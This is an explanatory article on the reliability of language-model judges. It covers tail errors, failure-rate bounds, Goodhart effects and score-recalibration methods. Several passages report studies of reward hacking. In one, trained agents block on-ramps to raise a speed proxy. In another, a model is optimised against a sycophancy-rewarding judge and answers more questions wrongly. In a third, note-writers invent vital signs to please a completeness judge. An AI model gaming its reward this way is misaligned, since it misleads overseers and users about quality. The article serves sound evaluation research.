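Judges can also agree with people for the wrong reasons. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. They added an apology to the start of a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked the judges which version was safer, though both were equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology so often that this version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points, while Command R Plus was almost unaffected. Judges that agreed more with human raters were not consistently better at ignoring such irrelevant phrases.

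A more realistic test compared responses from two different models, with the apology added to all of one model's responses. The apology raised that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, so such a judge favours whichever model apologises more. Newer judges may be less sensitive to apologies, but a high correlation with human scores would not be enough to show this.

Judges are also limited by their own knowledge. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges assessing whether answers were correct agreed well with human experts on questions they could answer themselves, but much less on questions they couldn't. Overall agreement hides this gap if the judge can answer most of the questions. Suppose a judge can answer 90 of 100 questions and agrees with experts on 95% of those, but on only half of the other ten. Its overall agreement is still 90.5%. In the study, giving the judges correct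 answers written by experts largely solved the problem. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom when a test depends on whether a complex mathematical solution is right or a piece of code works, because the judge may not be able to tell.

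## Rare and extreme cases that averages barely register

A model could match human harm ratings on 999 of 1,000 messages and score the most harmful one 0. If the human ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the correlation is still 0.994, whether Pearson's or Spearman's. The mean absolute error is only 0.01 points, because the one 10-point error is averaged over 1,000 messages. Even if the model scored the 17 most harmful messages 0, r would be 0.90.

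A second model also has an r of 0.994 but makes no serious errors. It misses every human rating by 0.32 points, half of them too high and half too low. Both models have a root mean squared error of 0.32. By mean absolute error, the first model looks about 30 times better despite its disastrous mistake.

### Measures that register the tail

Several other measures concentrate on the largest errors or the most extreme cases. Let $e_{(1)}$ be the largest absolute error in a test, $e_{(2)}$ the second largest, and so on. The maximum error is $e_{(1)}$. The 99th percentile of absolute error is the value that 99% of the errors don't exceed. The average error in the worst share $\alpha$ of $n$ cases, which risk managers in finance call expected shortfall, is

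$$T_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{(j)}, \qquad k = \alpha n$$

Evaluators can also calculate the error only among cases with an extreme reference rating, for example 9 or more.

| Measure | One 10-point error | 0.32 points off everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 99th percentile of absolute error | 0 | 0.32 |
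| Average error in the worst 1% | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Mean absolute error where people gave 9 or more | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Maximum error | 10 | 0.32 |

The 99th percentile doesn't show the failure because the failure affects only one case in 1,000. The maximum does show it, but a single wrong human label can produce the same value, and the maximum tends to grow as a test gets larger. The maximum is most useful as a reason to read the case that produced it.

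Errors on extreme cases are practical to study because evaluators can decide which cases count as extreme before they see any model scores, and then collect more of them. With a cut-off of 7, it also makes sense to count misses instead of averaging points. The first model misses one of the 100 messages that people rated 9 or more. But noise in the human ratings makes this comparison unfair to the model. If a fifth of the variance in the ratings is noise, and the true values and the noise both follow a bell curve, messages rated 4 points above average are really about 3.2 points above it, so even a perfect model would seem to underrate them.

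### What zero failures can establish

None of these measures can detect a failure that didn't occur in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If one message in 10,000 describes a medical emergency, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none.

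Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$, and because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system has no failures in $n$ trials, and $n$ is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero or had not yet had a disaster themselves. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, a developer would need three million trials without a failure.

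Here, $n$ should include only the cases in which the failure could have happened. If a test of 1,000 messages includes ten emergencies and the model handles all ten correctly, its failure rate in emergencies could still be as high as 26%. This figure comes from the exact formula because ten cases are too few for the shortcut. The limit also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the evaluator notices every failure. If a judge model detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

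Jones and colleagues get more information out of a small test by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. They estimate a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails once in 10,000 attempts looks safe in an ordinary test, but many such queries add up. For $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure is

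$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. To predict how risky the most dangerous query in a large deployment would be, researchers put the queries' probabilities of producing harmful answers on a transformed scale, fitted a straight line to the ten highest and extended it. They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

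Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for a quantity that most tests don't estimate at all, but it is a wide margin for a safety decision. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries. The forecasting method also assumes that the small test and the deployment involve the same kinds of queries, so it can't account for a new way of attacking the model.

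### When systems select by score

A developer who wants a harmless example might look for the lowest score among the 1,000 messages. Two messages score 0, one harmless and the other the most harmful in the set. Despite the correlation of 0.994, the developer has an even chance of picking the most harmful message.

Selection is much safer when errors follow a bell curve. If scores and true values are jointly normal with correlation $r$, a case that scores $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected true value $rz$ standard deviations above average, with a spread of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ standard deviations. When $r$ is 0.9 and the score is 3 standard deviations above average, the expected true value is 2.7 and the spread is about 0.44. Only about one such case in 20 has a true value less than 2 standard deviations above average.

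A score with the same correlation can be much more dangerous if its errors are rare and large. Suppose a judge rates 999 in 1,000 answers perfectly but gives a random one in 1,000 a bonus of 15.3 standard deviations. The correlation with true quality is still 0.9. Among the answers that score more than 3 standard deviations above average, about 70% got there through the bonus, and those are no better on average than random answers. The average quality of this high-scoring group is about 1.0 standard deviation above the overall average, compared with about 2.95 if the errors were normally distributed. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring answer out of 100,000 gets the best of the roughly 100 that received a bonus. Its expected quality is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, compared with almost 4 with normal errors.

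El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how this depends on the tails. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) They write the score as the true value plus an independent error. With normal errors, the correlation among the top-scoring cases shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. With power-law errors, where extreme values are far more common, and true values with a much thinner tail, it can turn negative. As a rough guide for such errors, they advise against selecting a share of cases smaller than

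$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{r^2} - 1}$$

For an r of 0.9, that is about half of the cases. A developer would need an r of 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely. The guide comes from an approximation for small errors, so it is least accurate at correlations like 0.9. A negative correlation among the top cases doesn't mean that selecting them is worse than choosing at random. In one example, the average true value rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to where it started.

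Another simulation modeled a recommendation algorithm with a measure that underestimated how addictive its content would be. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Of 100,000 candidate settings, the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best setting for that goal scored 56,539.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar contrast for cases that score above a rising threshold. Both results assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of the selected cases returns to the average of all cases. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit. They also sampled texts to test which result applies to two open reward models, which score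 chatbot responses during training. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring but indirect evidence, because they could observe only the rewards, not the errors, and they think real errors probably aren't independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and describes a case where large errors go together with low true values, so stricter selection drives the true value towards zero.

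### What a correlation guarantees for any kind of error

An evaluator rarely knows the shape of the tails, but the correlation alone still sets a limit on how badly selection can go. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved such a limit for systems trained on an imperfect reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a version that takes the worst true reward compatible with the correlation. For a simple choice among cases, the latter says that

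$$\text{gain} \geq r\delta - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \delta^2}$$

The gain is the rise in average true value compared with random choice, and $\delta$ is the rise in average score, both in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the selected cases depart from the original mix. For someone who keeps a share $\alpha$ of equally likely cases, it is $1/\alpha - 1$. The table applies the formula to normally distributed scores with an r of 0.9:

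| Share of cases kept | Expected gain with normal errors | Guaranteed gain with any errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 1.58 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 2.40 | −1.78 |
| 0.1% | 3.03 | −10.7 |

A correlation of 0.9 guarantees some benefit from keeping the top-scoring 10% of cases, however the errors are distributed, but no useful benefit from keeping only the top 1%, because those few cases could be the ones with enormous errors.

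In the example with 1,000 messages, a developer picks the most harmful message because it scored 0. The formula gives −1.73 standard deviations for this choice, which is exactly what the developer loses. No other set of true ratings with the same average, spread and correlation could have made the choice worse.

The guarantee covers only cases in the original mix. As Liu and colleagues note, the correlation places no constraint on situations the reference system never encountered, and a system that searches for high scores may well end up in such situations.

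### Training against an imperfect score

Picking the best of four answers, as in Landesberg's tests, selects for high scores far less strongly than training does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgments and then train a chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality people care about falls.

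Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base system. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base system encounters, and reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base system had. They demonstrated this in five environments. In one, a traffic simulation, the true goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed, which go together under ordinary driving. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

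The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The units differ between rows. "With penalty" means training also penalised the chi-squared divergence from the base system.

| Environment | Base system | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
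| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

All five proxies correlated with the true reward before training, but training on them without a penalty made every system worse. The penalty reversed this, but the last column shows only the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer couldn't identify without observing the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also stress that their theorem doesn't ensure an improvement. A developer can use it to check whether the guaranteed gain is above zero.

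A small average error is no safer than a high correlation here. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, proved an upper limit on the loss from training against a judge's scores $j$ instead of the true values $h$:

$$\text{loss} \leq \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot C \cdot \text{Var}(h - j)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation, and the variance of the error is measured on the outputs that an evaluator checks. $C$ is roughly the largest factor by which training can make any output more common than it was among the checked outputs. Because the formula uses the variance, a constant offset does no harm. But if training makes a one-in-a-million output appear half the time, $C$ is at least 500,000, and even a tiny error variance guarantees very little. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a limit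 that depends on the same two quantities, the reward model's error on its training data and a factor that amplifies this error when the chatbot moves to cases that were rare in that data.

A large upper limit doesn't prove that the loss will be large, so Dandapanthula and colleagues add a simple model in which it is. Ordinary outputs have a true value of 0, and the judge scores them correctly. Bad outputs have a true value of −1, but the judge gives them a positive score, for example +1. If one output in 1,000 is bad, the judge's mean absolute error is only 0.002. Training multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{\beta}$:

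| Strength of optimisation (β) | Share of bad outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 96% |

In this simple model, a correlation would reveal the judge's error, because it would be −1 in any sample that contained a bad output. But it can hide the error when ordinary outputs differ in quality. If their true values had a standard deviation of 1 and the judge scored them all correctly, r would be 0.998.

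The researchers found the same pattern with a real language model. Qwen3.8-27B answered 3.1% of trivia questions wrongly when the user had first voiced a wrong belief. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising for its scores raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge on 256 answers drawn from the model's normal behaviour left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and could not be used to detect the judge's mistake. When the researchers drew the 256 answers so that about half were wrong, the error rate fell to 2.1%. They allowed only two answers to each question, so they could calculate the effect of optimisation exactly instead of training the model.

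A second experiment trained a small model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, using a judge that scored how complete the notes were. Because the judge rewarded documented vital signs such as blood pressure, it also overrated notes that invented them. The researchers had the judge's instructions revised using eight labelled notes. When these were typical notes, training increased the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they were selected by a method that favours outputs the judge might overrate, the share fell to 1.0%. The reference ratings came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not from doctors, so the experiment is better evidence about how to choose labelled cases than about clinical quality.

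### Health evaluations that count the worst answers

Some health evaluations score the worst cases directly. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians, grades responses against criteria written by doctors. Besides an average score, it has a measure called worst-at-k. The evaluator draws $k$ responses to each conversation, keeps only the lowest score, and averages these minimums over all $N$ conversations:

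$$\text{worst-at-}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(s_{i1}, \ldots, s_{ik})$$

If each response has a 5% chance of a serious mistake, the chance that at least one of 16 responses contains one is 56%, so worst-at-16 is far more sensitive to such mistakes than the average.

OpenAI's o3 model averaged 0.60 on HealthBench in 2025, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o from August 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance was a third lower than the average, which for o3 would be about 0.40. Newer models have improved on average. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, as similar to the company's latest frontier models on an aggregate of health evaluations, but an aggregate doesn't show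 whether the worst answers improved as much.

A drop of a third can come from ordinary variation in scores, without the model ever giving disastrous advice. If the scores for one conversation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.11, the lowest of 16 is expected to be 0.20 below the average. Worst-at-k is also still an average over conversations, so a model that fails one conversation in 5,000 every time loses at most 0.0002 points for it (on a scale from 0 to 1), however large $k$ is.

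In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) counted the severely harmful errors 31 language models made on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases for benefit and harm. The best models made about 12 to 15 severe errors over the 100 cases, and the worst made about 40. Most severe errors (76.6%) were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test.

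Counting severe errors can rank systems differently from counting the patients put at risk. A program that always recommended only reassurance made 29 severe errors, fewer than the weakest models. But it made at least one severe error in one of every 3.5 cases, compared with one in 4.5 to one in 11.5 for the models, so the weakest models' severe errors were concentrated in fewer cases. These error rates don't show that doctors without AI would do better. The best model beat generalist physicians by 9.7 percentage points on a safety score that combines mild, moderate and severe harm.

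Wu and colleagues also checked whether general benchmarks predict safety. Across models, the safety score had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. Even the higher correlation leaves about 59% of the variance in safety scores unexplained. The researchers ran every model ten times with each of two prompts, which makes the results for these 100 cases precise but adds no information about rarer situations outside them.

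Different models can also make severe errors on the same questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on the RadSaFE-200 benchmark. When the models had no reference material, each of the 15 riskiest questions produced high-risk errors in more than half of them. All 34 models answered the riskiest question incorrectly, and 33 made a high-risk error on it. A hospital that asked several of these models for a second opinion on that question would have received dangerous advice from nearly all of them.

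## Correcting scores with human labels, and when correlation is enough

Offsets and scale errors do no harm when only the order of the scores matters, and otherwise they are often easy to remove. A developer can have people rate a small sample of cases and use their ratings to correct all the other scores. In the five-case example, two human ratings are enough to find that every score needs doubling, because the points lie exactly on a line.

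This gives correlation its best defence. Pearson's r predicts how accurate the scores will be after the best straight-line correction. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of $s_y$, the root mean squared error that remains is

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{corrected}} = s_y\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the 30 moral scenarios had a root mean squared error of 1.00 points. The ratings had a correlation of 0.991 with the human averages, which had a standard deviation of 2.89, so correcting them with the best-fitting line would reduce the error to about 0.39 points. This correction can also change which model looks best. Qwen-3-32B's moral ratings were closer to the human averages than GPT-5's, but GPT-5's had a higher correlation with them, so GPT-5 would probably be more accurate after correction.

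The defence only works if someone corrects the scores and the error is stable enough to correct. Bloom, for example, applies its cut-off of 7 to the judge's uncorrected scores.

### Straight-line and order-preserving recalibration

Recalibration means replacing each score with the human rating that it usually goes with. The developer draws a random sample of the cases that matter, has people rate them, and fits a rule that turns scores into ratings. For a straight line, the rule is

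$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}\,(x - \bar{x})$$

Suppose the judge's scores in the sample average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the human ratings average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation r is 0.8. A judge score of 5 then becomes 6 + 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 7.6.

The corrected scores have a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 2 for the human ratings, so they understate how many cases are at the extremes. If both sets follow a bell curve, people rate 6.7% of cases above 9, but only 3.0% of the corrected scores are that high.

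For probabilities, developers often use Platt scaling, which fits a line to the log-odds of the score $p$:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $q$ is the corrected probability. The constant $b$ lets Platt scaling move scores across 0.5, which temperature scaling cannot do. Platt scaling also works for ratings if the developer first rescales the human ratings to between 0 and 1, as *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes.

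Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower rating. It sorts the cases by score and looks for places where the human rating falls as the score rises. It merges the cases there, gives them their average rating, and repeats this until no falls remain:

| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Corrected score | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

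Isotonic regression makes the average corrected score equal the average human rating, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) relies on this property when it calibrates judges. Isotonic regression can fit a nonlinear relationship between scores and ratings, but it gives some different scores the same corrected value and needs more data than fitting a line. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfits when the scores take only a few distinct values, and that Platt scaling, which has two parameters, was the most robust default.

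Whichever rule the developer chooses, its error on the cases used to fit it will understate its error on new cases. A common check is five-fold cross-validation, in which the developer divides the labelled cases into five parts, fits the rule on four, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) did this with 330 expert scores, fitting a separate isotonic rule for each of three judge models and each type of score. The final rules were fitted to all 330 scores. Isotonic fitting always removes the average offset on the cases it uses, so the lack of an offset there isn't evidence that the rules work on new cases. The correction also left the scores closer together, because it raised all of them and the scale stopped at 5.

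### Fitting the correction to the reported quantity

A correction that fixes average ratings can leave other quantities wrong. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared scores from 33 judge-model set-ups with 4,501 ratings by workers who had assessed AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. On a nine-point scale, a 7 meant an answer was just good enough to use without edits.

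| Rater | Average gap from workers | Share of answers rated 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 0 | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.91 | 97.9% |

All 33 set-ups ordered pairs of answers better than chance. Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned judge ordered almost the same share of pairs correctly (59.5% and 59.6%), but their average scores differed by 4.4 points. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no offset but still accepted far too many answers, because its scores were clustered near the cut-off.

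Isotonic regression, checked on held-out tasks, reduced every average gap to nearly zero. But when Lyu and Thompson applied the cut-off of 7 to the corrected scores, the share of acceptable answers was still off by 10.7 percentage points for the median judge. Fitting the correction directly to the probability of a score of 7 or higher cut the error to 0.1 percentage points or less.

Predicting the same acceptance probability for every answer, without a judge, gave a similarly small error, so the small error after correction doesn't show that the judges were useful. The corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, though this partly reflects noise, since only one worker rated each answer.

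### Correcting a reported rate

Many evaluations report a rate, such as the share of answers that are harmful. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes distort such a rate. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is its detection rate, and its specificity $q_0$ is 1 minus its false-alarm rate. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge reports on average

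$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

For a judge that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 30% of the others, this gives:

| True rate | 5% | 10% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 33% | 36% | 75% | 87% |

The order survives, so this judge could rank systems correctly. But a system that fails twice as often as another, at 10% instead of 5%, seems to be only slightly worse. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

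$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For a reported rate of 33%, this is 0.03/0.6, or 5%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Dividing by J also magnifies uncertainty. If the judge labels $n$ cases, and people label $m_1$ true cases and $m_0$ others to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

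$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 1,000 judged cases and human labels for 100 true cases and 100 others, the corrected rate of 5% has a margin of error of 15 percentage points. Nearly all of this margin comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so it helps to label more cases that aren't true. Splitting the 200 labels as Lee and colleagues recommend, with about 156 for these cases and 44 for true ones, reduces the margin to 12 points.

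People could do much better here without the judge. If they labelled 200 randomly chosen cases and simply counted, the margin of error would be about 3 points. When sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$, and judge verdicts are free and unlimited, the corrected judge beats the same number of human labels only if

$$\theta(1-\theta) \geq \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}$$

A judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case passes this test when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. When the true rate is 5%, the judge would have to be right about 96% of the time to pass. Human labels alone are therefore often better for rare failures.

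Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes as labels. It reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they placed on the map of error rates would have done better than human labels alone on this benchmark, although GPT-4.1-mini would have on an easier one. Leaving the rates uncorrected can be worse. In a similar test, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that intervals around a badly biased judge's raw win rates never contained the true value.

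### How many labels a judge can save

Evaluators can combine a judge's scores with human labels. In prediction-powered inference, they average the judge's scores over all cases, then add the average of the human score minus the judge's score in the labelled sample. Weighting the judge's contribution keeps a poor judge from making the estimate much worse than one based on human labels alone.

The amount this can save depends on Pearson's r. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method can make $n$ human labels worth more than

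$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. With an r of 0.5, the labels count for at most a third more, and with an r of 0.9, about five times as much. Here correlation is exactly the right measure, since the labels remove the offset. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has an r of only 0.28 when the true rate is 5%, so it makes 200 labels worth at most 217.

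Dorner and colleagues also proved that r² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least 50% of the time but no more often than the tested model succeeds at its task. Such a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, the savings stayed below that limit, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts saved somewhat more labels. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task.

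Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that resembles the cases under test. Suppose the judge again flags 90% of true cases and clears 70% of the others, and that true cases make up half of the labelled sample but only 5% of the cases under test. The judge flags 60% of the labelled sample, which is 10 points too high. It flags 33% of the cases under test, so subtracting 10 points gives 23% instead of 5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 5%, because it requires only that the judge's two error rates be the same in both sets.

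### Modelling how judges deviate from people

A judge may also react to features that people weigh differently, such as length. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* models this, and its method is called Bridge. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that each answer has a hidden human score $Z_h$, and that the judge's hidden score is

$$Z_j = \beta Z_h + \gamma_1 X_1 + \gamma_2 X_2 + \ldots$$

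The factor $\beta$ captures a scale error, and each $\gamma$ captures how much a feature $X$ shifts the judge's ratings away from people's. People and the judge have separate cut-offs for turning hidden scores into ratings, which accounts for offsets. Fitting the model involves first computing $Z_j$ from the probability that the judge gives each possible rating, then finding the parameter values that best predict the human ratings.

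They tested six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,780 answers that people had rated on a five-level scale and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They fitted the model to between 20 and 320 human labels and tested it on held-out data. Even without any features, the model predicted human ratings more accurately than the raw judges and was better calibrated, and this basic correction produced most of the improvement.

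With features included, all six judges scored long answers lower than people did on both datasets. This contradicts the common view that judges favour length. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the difference arises because they compared single answers, whereas earlier work compared averages for whole systems. They didn't change the length of any answer, so their results are only associations. The correction can also mislead if one hidden score doesn't describe what people value.

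The UK AI Security Institute's framework in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is better suited to finding which grader is biased and by how much. It uses a Bayesian regression to predict each score from the grader, the model that wrote the answer, the question and the answer's length. A term for each pairing of grader and model shows whether a grader favours models from its own family. Every estimate has an uncertainty interval, and the regression can be part of the main evaluation.

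In one example, people and judge models seem to disagree badly, with a Krippendorff's alpha below zero. Agreement rises substantially once the regression removes each grader's average strictness, so differences in average strictness caused most of the disagreement. All of the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover such patterns, but not how biased real judges are.

### Errors that differ between models or groups

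Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that is more lenient towards weaker models can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the marking key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and A gets 5 more right while B gets 10 more. Each extra correct answer contradicts the key, so A scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 90.

A correction doesn't help if it assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points as judged by Mistral Large, with 95% intervals in brackets.

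| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| One correction for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate corrections | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where it barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The difference between the two models' scores already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction divided it by about 0.38, making it almost three times as large. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J with an interval. This would have given a clear warning in biology, but in mathematics the interval for the difference in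 J included zero and the shared correction still went wrong.

The same problem arises with groups of cases. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers in both English and Swahili, but wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers in English and 50% in Swahili. Each language has the same number of answers, and 5% of the answers in each are harmful. The judge flags 14% of the English answers and 52% of the Swahili answers, or 33% overall. Correcting with the average false-alarm rate of 30% gives the right overall harmful rate of 5%, but gives −27% for English and 37% for Swahili.

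The remedy is to measure the judge's error rates in each group, correct each group's score separately and then average the corrected scores, as Lee and colleagues propose for factors such as answer length. This requires enough human labels in every group.

### Lost information and new kinds of cases

As in Landesberg's tests, recalibration can't break ties. Llama 3.3 70B gave equal scores to most of the answers in the workers' study. Of the pairs that workers rated differently, it gave different scores to the two answers in only 5.1%.

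Evaluators may be able to keep more information by asking the model each question several times before reducing its answers to one number. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, did this for simulated answers to surveys and school tests. They trained a correction on all the repeated answers instead of just one. The correction predicted individual people's answers with 24% to 71% less error than the uncorrected model, depending on the dataset. Repetition helps only if the variation in the model's answers is related to the human answers.

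A correction can also fail when the cases change. GPT-4o-mini rated freeing "rightfully" convicted prisoners 3.81, while people rated it −1.35. The best-fitting line for the model's ratings of the original moral scenarios would lower that 3.81 only to about 3.1, leaving an error of more than 4 points.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with 13 judges and eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summaries. They fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another, 1,176 times. Platt scaling fitted on the old task had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new task. Each test used only 24 items and most of the judges were small, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

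They also proved that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it or further assumptions. The same scores can occur in two situations where the true probabilities differ by 0.5, so any corrected score must be at least 0.25 off in one of them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a correction carried over from elsewhere can be invalid when error rates vary with features of the case.

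### Smaller errors for individuals, larger errors in effects

Mean absolute error is no safer as a general-purpose measure. Researchers who test a message on simulated people want to know the message's effect, which is the average answer of people who saw it minus the average answer of those who didn't. If a simulation's average error is $e_1$ for people who saw the message and $e_0$ for the others, its error in the effect is $e_1 - e_0$. A simulation whose answers are 20 points too high for everyone therefore gets the effect exactly right. One whose answers are 3 points too high for people who saw the message and 3 points too low for the others has a much smaller mean absolute error, but its estimate of the effect is off by 6 points.

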